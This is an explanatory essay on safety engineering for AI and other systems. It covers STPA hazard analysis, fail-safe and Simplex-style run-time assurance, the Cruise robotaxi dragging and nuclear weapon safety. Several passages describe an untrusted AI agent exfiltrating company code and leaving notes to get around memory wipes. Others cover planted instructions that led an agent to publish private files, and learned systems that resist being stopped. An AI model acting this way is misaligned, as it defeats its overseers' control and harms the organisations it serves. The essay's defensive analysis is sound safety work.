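System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed at MIT, begins with the outcomes that people want to avoid. It treats an accident as a loss of control, whether or not anything failed. A controller, which can be a person, a program or a management team, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands using a model of the state of the process. If that model is wrong, a controller that has not failed can still give a disastrous command, as the lander's software did.

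The analyst first names the losses and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the controllers, commands and feedback. For every command, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous if the command were missing, given in the wrong circumstances, given too early or too late, stopped too soon or continued too long. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each dangerous case and writes constraints to prevent it. For Kletz's reactor, Control Global's *Lessons from Texas City* gives what appears to be the relevant constraint, that water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst is added. This constraint does not involve gearboxes and would have prevented the release whatever had set off the alarm.

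Suppose that a small company gives an AI agent the job of keeping its file server from filling up. The agent can list, read, write and delete files, and it takes instructions from an office manager. There are two losses to avoid: the company permanently loses data it needs, or the staff cannot work. The hazards follow from them:

- H1: The agent can destroy the only copy of a file that the company needs.
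- H2: The server has too little free space for new work.

The analyst can see a weakness as soon as the control structure is drawn. The manager learns about deletions only from the agent's reports, so if the agent is mistaken about what it deleted, the manager will be too. The analyst then asks the four questions about the "delete" command.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Constraint |
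|---|---|---|
| Missing | The agent deletes nothing while the server fills up (H2) | The server must alert the manager when free space falls below 10 percent |
| Given in the wrong circumstances | The agent deletes the only copy of the accounts (H1) | The server must keep a copy of every deleted file on another machine for 30 days |
| Too early or too late | The agent deletes a folder while a backup is still copying it (H1) | The server must refuse deletions until the backup is complete |
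| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent goes on deleting after it has freed enough space (H1) | The server must refuse further deletions once free space reaches the target |

The agent might delete the accounts for many reasons. It might mistake a folder called "old" for rubbish, or misread a vague instruction. An attacker might have planted an instruction in a file that it reads. Its training might have left it with a tendency that nobody has discovered. The second constraint protects the accounts in all of these cases, because the server enforces it whatever the agent decides. The company needs a second machine for this protection.

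The example also shows how an analyst can overlook a way of causing harm. An agent that can write files can destroy the accounts without deleting them, by replacing them with an empty document. Nothing in the table prevents this, although H1 covers destroying the only copy of a file by any means. A careful analyst would ask the same questions about the "write" command and tighten the constraint so that the server keeps the earlier version whenever a file's contents change. If the agent can also run its own programs, the commands no longer form a fixed list, so the constraint must apply to the storage itself.

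### How well the method works

The best comparison that Leveson cites comes from a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, a team of experts analysed it using HAZOP, the chemical industry's usual method, which considers deviations such as "no flow" as well as failures. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement to shut off a gas supply valve when part of the plant tripped, and the omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team later applied STPA without knowing about the fire. Both teams found ordinary problems such as blocked valves, and Leveson reports that their results differed mainly in what the HAZOP team had not adequately considered. This is good evidence that experts can produce a very long list and still miss a cause of a later accident. It is weaker evidence that STPA is better, because it covers a single plant and John Thomas of MIT, who co-wrote the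 study, also wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson.

Software companies have some experience with the method too. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a Google pilot in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose correction would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

*Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a government-funded STPA of a highly consequential information system. The team was very talented, but its work was not meeting the sponsor's expectations. A team can answer all four questions about every command and still produce a poor analysis if it has drawn the wrong control structure.

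### Applications to AI

Early work on AI mostly asked whether the older methods were suitable. In summer 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies and introduced them to failure mode and effects analysis and STPA. They concluded that both methods could usefully structure work on social and ethical risks but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. The practitioners were giving first reactions, so the interviews are better evidence about whether companies would adopt the methods than about whether the methods find the right hazards.

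Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that analysts should look for hazards in the whole system around a model, including its users and institutions. One of his examples is the 2016 Florida crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not brake for a lorry crossing the road, and the driver died. Investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing lorries, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. A list of ways the camera could break would have missed both problems. Dobbe proposes either making the system detect such lorries or confining it to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard.

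More recent studies have analysed AI agents in detail. Mylius used STPA to examine an untrusted agent that does research inside an AI company and might smuggle out the company's code. The company wipes the agent's memory between tasks to stop it from building up a plan, but Mylius found that the agent could leave notes for itself in ordinary files. The security team might also detect an attempt but delay the shutdown because of pressure to finish important research. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these problems, and no other team analysed the same scenario with another method.

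Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined a coding agent at a generic AI company and found controls that could act too late. The safety team can order an agent stopped, but that doesn't help if approval is slow or the warning sits in a queue. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they review their agents' sessions afterward, so a warning about a piece of code may arrive after the company has adopted it. Testing the off switch would show that it works but would not reveal these delays. Applying a companion method to the companies' published safety frameworks revealed a named authority who could expand an AI system's deployment but none who could reduce it.

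Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they worked from public documents and could not confirm that any of the problems occur in practice. They also note that other analysts would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They gave no estimates of severity or likelihood because the data needed are not public, so a company that relied on their results would have to use its own incident and monitoring records to decide what to fix first.

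They also used a language model to suggest loss scenarios, and warn that the results are candidates and may be incomplete. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool. The hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls, a report emailed with errors unresolved, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. An omission from a hazard list is particularly hard to notice, so these flaws could do more damage than a visible mistake.

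The hardest cases remain largely unexplored. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use the method to classify the ways people could lose control of an AI system. They leave out whether the system's goals match its makers' intentions, and have not fully addressed groups of interacting agents or systems that modify their own training. They consider it an open question whether the method would work for AI with general human-level abilities.

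### Unknown scenarios on the road

Engineers can put lifeboats on a ship without predicting every cause of a shipwreck. Dulac and colleagues use this example against the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend tightly on one another. They accept that engineers usually can't predict every accident in such a system, but argue that analyzing its hazards thoroughly can still prevent whole classes of accident. Leveson's 2026 paper builds on the same idea, defining risk by how well a system's controls enforce its safety constraints instead of by the probability of failures.

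The argument is sound but incomplete, because a safeguard that protects against many causes of failure can also introduce a new one. Dulac and colleagues themselves describe the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium installed for extra safety broke off in 1966, blocked the coolant and led to a partial meltdown. Engineers therefore also have to analyse any safeguard they add.

Carmakers cannot rely on barriers alone because cars have to share the road with people. Car safety standards deal with unknown dangers more directly. The older standard, ISO 26262, covers electronic systems that malfunction. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cars in which everything works but the design cannot handle the situation, as in the Florida crash. It sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers deal with known hazardous scenarios by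 improving the car or restricting where it can drive. They search for unknown ones with simulations and road tests, and add each one they find to the known group. They have to make a convincing case that the remaining risk is acceptable, but do not have to prove that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain.

The chance of meeting a kind of scenario that nobody has seen can be estimated from the number of scenarios that have appeared exactly once. I. J. Good developed this statistical method from an idea of Alan Turing's. If a test fleet records 10,000 difficult encounters and 40 of them are the only examples of their kind, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is about 40 in 10,000, or 0.4 percent. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the new kind will be, and it holds only if the cars keep driving in similar conditions.

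ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to AI in road vehicles. It covers training data, the evidence a safety argument needs, and monitoring after the cars are on the road. Monitoring matters because retraining can change a network's responses, so a scenario known to be safe may stop being safe after an update. Under ISO 21448, that scenario would return to the unknown group, even though nothing on the road had changed.

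### Whether hazards can be listed when failures cannot

The ways a narrow controller can fail can largely be listed in advance. Suppose a neural network sets the water valve in Kletz's reactor. Its only output is a valve position, so whatever goes wrong inside it, the result is too much water or too little, at the wrong time or for too long. The main hazard is a temperature or pressure above what the vessel can withstand. A simple interlock that blocks the catalyst unless water is flowing would protect the plant without anyone having to understand the network.

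A list can name a hazard without establishing how quickly it could develop, as happened at Moerdijk. Excess pressure is an obvious hazard in a reactor, and the plant had relief devices for it. But the designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this to be true, and nobody repeated them when the catalyst's composition changed. The company therefore lacked the up-to-date knowledge of the chemistry it needed to work out how fast the pressure could rise.

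A general-purpose agent is much harder to analyze this way. The possible losses still fit on a page, because they fall into a few broad kinds, such as loss of life, money, data or secrets. But many of the hazards are too vague for anyone to act on. For example, Carlucci and colleagues list a mismatch between the safeguards and the model's actual capabilities. This is a real hazard, but a company can detect it only by measuring those capabilities correctly, which is the problem it started with.

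*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) covers only agents with a single task, because precise safety requirements are hard to state for general-purpose ones. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells colleagues why. Using STPA, Doshi and colleagues derive a rule that no email may contain information private to someone other than its recipient, and they propose a separate program to check every action before it happens. They also built a mathematical model of the agent's tools and had a computer search all sequences of actions up to a set length. The search quickly found leaks when the model had no such rules, and found none once they were added. This guarantee depends on correct privacy labels, because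 the rule would allow an email disclosing the appointment if the calendar had labelled it "public".

Some rules of this kind would also work for an agent with many tasks. Doshi and colleagues mention a case in which planted instructions led an agent on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to read private files and publish their contents. An agent with 20 tools can use them in 3.2 million sequences of five steps, too many for anyone to review. A rule that private data must never reach a public page covers every sequence in which the data stay labeled as private.

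No comparable rule covers the model that Betley and colleagues trained. Its harmful answers, like its good ones, were ordinary text sent to the person who had asked for it. A checking program would have to judge whether the advice was bad, and would probably need to be a learned system itself. The claim that hazards can be listed therefore depends as much on the kind of harm as on the breadth of the agent. Engineers can write enforceable constraints on deleting files, making payments and leaking records even when they cannot predict what the agent will do. They can also name bad advice as a hazard, but they still have to estimate how often the model will give it.

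## Fail-safe design and the need for a safe state

Once engineers have named a hazard, they have to decide what the machine should do when something goes wrong. In much of industry the answer is that it should stop. Fail-safe design makes the stop dependable, and it has four parts:

- a safe state, in which the machine does no harm
- a way to detect trouble
- a transition that reliably takes the machine to the safe state
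- components whose likely failures push the machine towards the safe state

### Trains, reactors and aircraft

George Westinghouse's first air brake for trains, in 1869, was not fail-safe. Air pressure pushed the brakes on, so a burst hose left the train with no brakes. In 1872 he reversed the arrangement, and railways still use the principle. A compressor on the locomotive fills a pipe that runs the length of the train, and the pipe fills a tank on every carriage. While the pipe stays pressurised, a valve on each carriage keeps the brakes off. When the pressure drops, the valve lets air from the carriage's own tank push the brakes on.

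The driver stops the train by letting air out of the pipe. A burst hose or a broken coupling also lets air out, so the valve applies the brakes then too. Because each carriage carries its own air, even carriages that have broken away will stop. A stopped train is nearly always harmless, although if it catches fire in a tunnel, the driver may do better to keep going.

Automatic air brakes handle sudden leaks better than slow ones. In July 2013 a driver parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He set too few handbrakes to hold it and relied on the locomotives' air brakes as well. Firefighters later responded to a small fire by shutting down the engine, which also stopped the compressor. The air leaked too slowly to trigger the automatic brakes, and about an hour later the train rolled into the town, derailed and burned, killing 47 people.

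In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the temperature, pressure or power goes outside its limits, the protection system cuts the current and the rods drop, stopping the chain reaction within seconds. A power cut has the same effect. But radioactive decay still produces heat, equal to about 6 percent of full power just after shutdown and about half a percent a day later (180 megawatts and then about 15 in a reactor with 3,000 megawatts of heat output). At Fukushima in 2011, the rods went in as designed, but the tsunami disabled the cooling and three cores melted. A reactor's safe state is therefore "shut down and cooled", and the cooling usually needs working machinery.

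Shutting down an aircraft in flight does not make it safe, so its designers try to keep it working after a failure. A fail-soft system keeps working at a reduced level, as a twin-engined airliner does when it loses one engine. A fail-operational system keeps its full function, as some automatic landing systems do when a computer fails just above the runway. Fail-operational designs need spare components, which help only if whatever caused the first failure does not disable them too.

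Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a fixed-wing aircraft can wait safely by flying in a circle that its computer has checked for obstacles, and a spacecraft can wait in a safe orbit. The circle is safe only until the aircraft runs low on fuel, so someone has to find a better solution before then.

### When the safety mechanism does the damage

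In 1971 a French weather satellite was supposed to collect readings from 141 balloons. Instead, it sent 72 of them the command to self-destruct. There was no emergency, and all the damage came from this command, which the designers had included as a safeguard against balloons that went astray. Leveson's survey *Software safety* (1986) cites the *Aviation Week* report, "Blown balloons".

A safety mechanism has to prevent more harm than it causes. Suppose a driverless car meets a real emergency once in 100,000 hours, and its monitor prevents a crash in nine out of ten such emergencies by braking hard. The monitor also brakes hard for no reason once in 1,000 hours, so there are 100 false alarms for every real emergency. If one false alarm in 100 leads to a rear-end crash, the monitor causes ten crashes for every nine it prevents. Tests that covered only real emergencies would miss the crashes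 it causes and make it look effective.

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision system takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. While his instructor shouted at him over the radio, the system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

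According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system's designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions only third. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. If it had wrong data about which way is up, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

The timing of the automatic recovery came from a 1995 study in which pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The engineers concluded from the results that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

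### An early map from engineering to machine learning

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) was one of the first attempts to apply safety strategies from engineering to learned systems. Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, matched four general strategies with machine learning techniques.

| Strategy | Engineering example | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Keeping hydrogen out of an airship | Models that people can read, using only factors that cause the outcome |
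| Safety reserves | Building a part to carry more than its expected load | Training for the worst plausible data instead of the average |
| Safe fail | Fuses, boiler safety valves, dead man's switches on trains | A "reject option", in which the model gives no answer and a person decides |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, posted warnings | Interfaces that guide non-specialists, and open code and data |

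Varshney's framework is still useful, but the systems have changed. Varshney divided applications into consequential ones, such as diagnosing patients or approving loans, and harmless ones, such as choosing the top story on a news site. The harmless ones made billions of predictions and had plenty of data, while the consequential ones often made few predictions from data that might not be representative. A chatbot that gives medical advice to millions of people is consequential but operates at the scale Varshney associated with harmless applications. No one has built an interpretable model that can do what a large language model does, so developers who want its abilities have to give up much of Varshney's version of inherently safe design.

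The reject option also assumes that a person has time to take over. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) acknowledged that human review is too slow for decisions made in milliseconds, which allow time only for something like a dead man's switch. Engineers have since put much more work into automatic fallbacks, which by 2021 Hobbs and colleagues were calling the emerging "dominant approach" to enforcing safety in real-world autonomous systems.

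### Detecting that a learned system is wrong

A burst brake pipe necessarily loses pressure, but a neural network's mistake produces no comparable sign. The obvious substitute is the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. The system can stop or request help when confidence is low.

Confidence is most useful on inputs like those in the training data. Consider an invented classifier that judges whether a lump is malignant from its width alone. Training has produced this formula:

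confidence that the lump is malignant = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = 2 × (width in centimetres − 3)

A 3 cm lump gets a 50 percent probability of malignancy, a 3.5 cm lump gets 73 percent and a 2 cm lump gets 12 percent. These figures may be a fair guide if the training data included many lumps of about these sizes. But if a nurse measures the 2 cm lump in millimetres and types 20, the score s becomes 34, and the confidence that the lump is malignant comes within about two parts in 10¹⁵ of certainty. A reject option that withholds only low-confidence answers would let this one through, although it most needs checking.

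Many neural networks have the same weakness, because their scores can keep growing as inputs move away from the training data. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore recommend sending cases with rare combinations of features to a person, however confident the model is. In a project to predict which IBM employees would resign, one such case was an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion. The data included nobody similar, so the project's staff examined the case by hand.

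An out-of-distribution detector automates this check by measuring how unusual an input is. One common type compares the network's internal values for a new image with those for its training images, and raises an alarm if even the closest match is too different. Designers set the threshold for this difference, and lowering it reduces misses but causes more false alarms. On OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 percent of familiar images. In results from 2023 and 2024 with a standard image classifier, leading detectors at that setting still missed more than half of the images from unfamiliar categories that resembled familiar ones. They did much better on images that looked very different from the familiar ones, such as close-ups of textures.

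False alarms are also a problem. If a car's camera takes ten pictures a second and the detector wrongly rejects 5 percent of them, the detector raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. A car that stopped each time would hardly move. Its designers could require several alarms in a row before the car stops, but that would delay the response to real trouble.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not show whether a network's answer was wrong, because a network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly and misclassify a familiar one. In language models, the probability of the next word also depends partly on how the model might phrase the answer. "Paris" and "the French capital" may split the probability between them although both are correct. A common misconception can get a high probability because many people have written it down.

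These detectors are better suited to prompting further checks than to triggering an emergency stop. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) considered uncertainty estimates and out-of-distribution detection but left both for future work. Their safety monitor instead tracks the machine's physical state, and they treat the neural network as untrustworthy from the start.

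### Handing over to a simpler controller

This approach is called run-time assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. It combines a capable controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple backup controller that engineers understand well, and a monitor that switches between them. The capable controller can be a neural network or a person, like the F-16 pilot.

The monitor has to act before the harm becomes unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. Engineers therefore work out a smaller set of states, S, from which the backup can keep the machine out of harm indefinitely. If x is the current state, u is the command that the capable controller proposes, and F(x, u) is the state that would follow, the switching rule is:

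- If F(x, u) is in S, carry out u.
- Otherwise, carry out the backup's command.

The machine never leaves S, whatever the capable controller proposes. It starts in S, and a proposed command takes effect only if the next state is also in S. When the monitor rejects a command, the backup takes over and, by the definition of S, keeps the machine there. This guarantee requires no proof about the neural network, although engineers can prove some properties of certain networks.

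For a car approaching a wall, the backup is to brake as hard as possible. A car with speed v and braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so it is in S as long as v²/2a is no more than its distance from the wall. Suppose the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and is moving at 20 metres per second, 43 metres from the wall, so it needs 40 metres to stop. A faulty neural network keeps proposing to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks each proposal for the next tenth of a second.

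| Check | Predicted speed | Predicted distance to wall | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2 m/s | 40.99 m | 40.80 m | Allow |
| 2 | 20.4 m/s | 38.96 m | 41.62 m | Reject and brake |

At the second check the car is 40.99 metres from the wall and moving at 20.2 metres a second. It brakes and stops 19 centimetres short.

The developers could retrain the network every week without changing this result. Hobbs and colleagues consider this a major advantage because engineers do not have to verify the safety mechanism again whenever the main controller changes. When a learned system is updated, the old version's record becomes less useful, and the mechanism solves much of this problem. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that the mechanism should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

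The guarantee holds only if the figures it relies on are correct. If the road is wet and the car can only brake at 4 metres per second squared, it hits the wall at about 9 metres per second. The designers can plan for wet roads, but then the monitor will intervene more than 50 metres from the wall even on dry ones. The monitor also needs an accurate distance to the wall. If the car measures this only with a neural network that interprets camera images, and the network fails to recognise the wall, the monitor will allow the car to drive into it.

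Nesti and colleagues tested the approach on two small machines, a pendulum that balances upright on a rotating arm and a wheeled rover. The pendulum falls over if the controller switches off, so its safe state requires active control. The team calculated a region from which a simple controller could always restore the pendulum's balance, and made the monitor switch to that controller before the pendulum left the region. For the rover, they set simple limits on speed and on the distance from obstacles, which engineers can do when the equations are too hard to write down for every dangerous situation.

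The neural networks and the safety functions ran on the same computer chip in separate software environments. The backup handled the networks' unsafe behaviour on both machines, and could also take over when a network's output arrived too late. This is good evidence that the switching works on machines with simple hazards, though the team acknowledges that balancing a pendulum does not strictly require a neural network.

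Switching control back also needs care, because alternating rapidly between controllers can make a machine unstable. Some designs keep the backup in charge until the machine is well clear of danger or a person has checked it. If a machine has several monitors, their safe responses may conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most critical danger first, so an aircraft might leave its permitted airspace to avoid hitting the ground.

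Engineers are now applying the pattern to much more general models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that large general-purpose models should not have unlimited authority over safety-critical behaviour, and stresses that the backup does not have to do everything the main controller can. For a delivery robot, a backup that can only stop it may be enough. *GURU* (2026) uses a rules engine to choose between the proposals of learned agents and the results of validated programs, such as one that keeps aircraft apart.

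The pattern is weaker where no physical law predicts the next state. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate that checks AI agents' proposed changes to cloud computing systems. The gate can reliably block a change that has not gone through the required checks. But whether an approved change, such as a new access rule, is a mistake depends on what it means for the business, and the paper describes this part of the assurance as probabilistic.

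### The robotaxi that pulled over

The standard fallback for a driverless car is the "minimal risk condition", which the engineering body SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The car might stop in its lane or pull over to the kerb. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that nobody has to show that the risk is minimal, despite the name.

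On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

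Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the accident from reports commissioned by Cruise. The car's software had detected a collision but classified it as a side impact. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the consultancy Exponent found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and got its own position wrong. Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The car eventually stopped because a wheel slipping against the woman's legs triggered a separate fallback. Without that fallback, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

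Cruise had all four parts of a fail-safe design in some form, but the transition required the car to move. To do so safely, the car had to detect what was around and beneath it, and it had just lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away. The fallback therefore depended on the same perception that had failed. The air brake avoids this problem because a carriage can stop without information about why the pressure fell.

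Koopman argues that the car should have waited for a remote operator before moving again. Operators connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over. His shorter paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), concludes that waiting for an operator's confirmation, or keeping a safety driver in the car, could have prevented the dragging. Both papers rely on partly redacted reports, but this conclusion depends on little more than the timeline of events.

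Stranded Cruise cars had blocked traffic and obstructed emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have influenced the design choice to keep moving. On a motorway, a car that stays in its lane after a minor bump might cause a worse crash. No single stopping place is safest in every situation, but the choice is easier after a suspected collision with a person, because staying still for half a minute usually does little harm and moving may drag the person along. A rule to stay put until someone has checked would only have required the car to detect the collision, which it did.

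### A refusal and a half-finished task

A chatbot's safe state is a refusal, which is much easier to reach than the side of a road is for a car. The chatbot can stop at any word, although it cannot take back what the user has already read. A refusal can still do harm, for example by delaying someone who asks how to help a friend who has taken an overdose. The chatbot can reduce this harm by giving the number of a poison centre when it refuses, which is a fail-soft response.

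Detection is the weak part. When a chatbot relies on its own training to refuse, the same model that might write a harmful answer also has to detect that it would be harmful. If the model is confidently wrong about a drug dose, the error won't trigger a refusal. A separate checking program would also miss some harmful answers and flag some harmless ones.

Stopping an agent can create a hazard. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database and deletes each old record after copying it. If someone stops it halfway, each database has half of the records and the staff can use neither. The agent could instead copy all the records, check the copy, switch the staff to the new database and only then delete the old one. If nobody changes the records during the move, a complete copy always exists, so anyone can stop the agent at any time without losing data. Database software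 offers similar protection through transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or are all undone.

Hobbs and colleagues similarly require that a backup controller never take an action that leaves no safe option. An agent's designers can apply the same test to each step by asking whether stopping just after it would do harm. Reading a file or writing a draft passes the test. Sending an email may fail because nobody can reliably unsend it, and making the first of two linked payments may fail too. The agent should complete its checks before such a step, and the designers need a plan for an interruption just after it.

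Surgical robots show that a safe state may also depend on people. Varshney and Alemzadeh write that when a robot fails, the surgeon can finish by conventional methods, postpone the operation or restart the system. A robot that stops leaves the operation unfinished, so the fallback requires a surgeon who can still do the operation without it. Incidents have interrupted operations or caused minor injuries even though the robots had fail-safe mechanisms.

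### When fail-safe design works for a learned component

Engineers can rely on fail-safe design for a learned component if these conditions hold:

- The system has a safe state for every situation it may meet, and the state lasts until help arrives.
- Something other than the learned component measures how close the system is to the hazard.
- The backup can reach the safe state from anywhere the monitor lets the system go, even with the worst delays and sensor errors that the designers expect.
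- A loss of power, data or the monitor itself leads to the safe state.
- False alarms are rare or cheap enough that operators leave the mechanism switched on.

A learned system might also act in ways that make it harder to stop, so the mechanism should not depend on its cooperation.

A neural network that sets the cooling water in a chemical reactor can meet these conditions. A thermometer measures the danger directly, and a spring can open the water valve and close the catalyst valve if the power fails. The designers still need to know how fast the reaction can heat up, which Shell did not know at Moerdijk. A driverless car on slow city streets meets most of the conditions most of the time. It can nearly always stop, and radar or laser sensors can measure the distance to an obstacle without identifying it first. But the car can still cause harm if it moves again after stopping, as it did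 in the Cruise accident.

A chatbot that gives medical advice fails the second condition, because no instrument measures how close an answer is to harming someone. An agent can do better if its tools allow only reversible steps, because reaching a safe state then doesn't depend on detecting a mistake in time.

A nuclear weapon is an easier case in one respect, because it is already in its safe state while it sits in storage. Its safety switches, called strong links, keep it in that state when they fail. Its designers had to make sure that no accident could move it out of that state, but they did not have to detect an accident and then bring the weapon to a stop.

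## How nuclear weapons are kept from detonating in accidents nobody foresaw

The first American nuclear weapons could not cause a nuclear explosion in storage because they were incomplete. Crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it only shortly before use, often in the aircraft on the way to the target. In 1950 a bomber carrying a nuclear bomb crashed near Albuquerque, but the bomb could not have caused a nuclear explosion because the capsule was not inside it. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this arrangement the "ultimate" in detonation safety. Both worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

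### Sealed weapons

Separate capsules exposed workers to more radiation, were risky to insert in mid-flight, and could not be inserted into a ballistic missile's warhead after launch (Wolfgang 2012, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*). Assembly also took time, which the United States feared it would not have if the Soviet Union struck first. From the late 1950s, factories therefore sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon. Every weapon was now complete from the day it was made, and only switches kept electrical energy away from the parts that would set it off.

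Officials trusted the switches to prevent an accidental detonation. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk a "negligible factor", and a briefing officer assured President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). Sandia's experts were less confident, concluding in a 1959 study that absolute safety was impossible as long as weapons had to be ready for use, and that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

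Weaver (2014), in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, describes a military study that assumed the public would accept nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters, and recommended a limit of one accidental explosion in 100,000 years for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 years for atomic bombs. Another estimated that, with the weapons loaded onto aircraft, the chance of an accidental explosion per decade was one in five for a hydrogen bomb and 100 percent for an atomic bomb.

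### Goldsboro

Many of the early safety switches had small motors that ran on 28 volts, the ordinary supply on an aircraft. The crew could apply that voltage from the cockpit, but a loose or damaged wire could also apply it by accident. Other devices enabled the weapon only after it had undergone the acceleration or air pressure of a real mission. They offered little protection if a bomb fell out of an aircraft by accident, because it would undergo much the same acceleration and pressure as one dropped on purpose.

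On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two four-megaton hydrogen bombs fell from it. The breakup pulled the safety pins out of one bomb, as a deliberate release would have. The bomb's parachute opened, and it went through its normal arming sequence on the way down. It did not detonate because one switch was still set to "safe". The other bomb's parachute failed to open, so it did not get as far through the sequence. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside it, and the bomb could not detonate without them.

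Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) reports his finding that one of the bomb's four safety mechanisms had no effect in the air and that the aircraft's break-up defeated two others. That left a single low-voltage switch, and Jones pointed out that short circuits or human error had sometimes left such switches already enabled on bombers in flight.

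Only one of the bomb's four safeguards prevented a detonation at Goldsboro. That switch worked as its designers intended, but the accident resembled a normal release so closely that more safeguards of the same kind might have failed as the other three did.

Two accidents within four days in December 1964 were even harder to foresee. At a missile silo in South Dakota, someone checking the security electronics repeatedly removed and replaced a fuse, which set off a small rocket on the missile. The warhead fell 75 feet to the floor of the silo, according to the National Security Archive. In Indiana, the jet blast from one bomber helped push another off an icy taxiway. The bomber that left the taxiway hit a concrete electrical box and caught fire with five nuclear weapons on board. Wolfgang notes that the weapons' designers had not anticipated extreme cold followed by intense heat.

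### A standard that nobody could test

A typical safety requirement of the 1960s limited the probability of an accidental detonation to one in a million, without specifying whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. According to Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, the ambiguity worried Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official responsible for atomic weapons. If the figure applied to each weapon and the country had 10,000 of them, the national risk was about one in a hundred, which no politician could accept. Sandia's engineers had meant one in a million for each accident.

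In March 1968 Walske issued new limits, now known as the Walske criteria. They apply before the weapon receives the signals that prepare it for use:

- In normal conditions, the probability of a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash, it must not exceed one in a million per accident.

The weapon must also remain fully reliable in normal conditions, whereas in abnormal ones it only has to stay safe. With 10,000 weapons, the limit for normal conditions implies a national risk of one in 100,000, which Stevens considers "probably an acceptable level". The limit for abnormal conditions applies only once an accident has happened, so it doesn't restrict the number of accidents.

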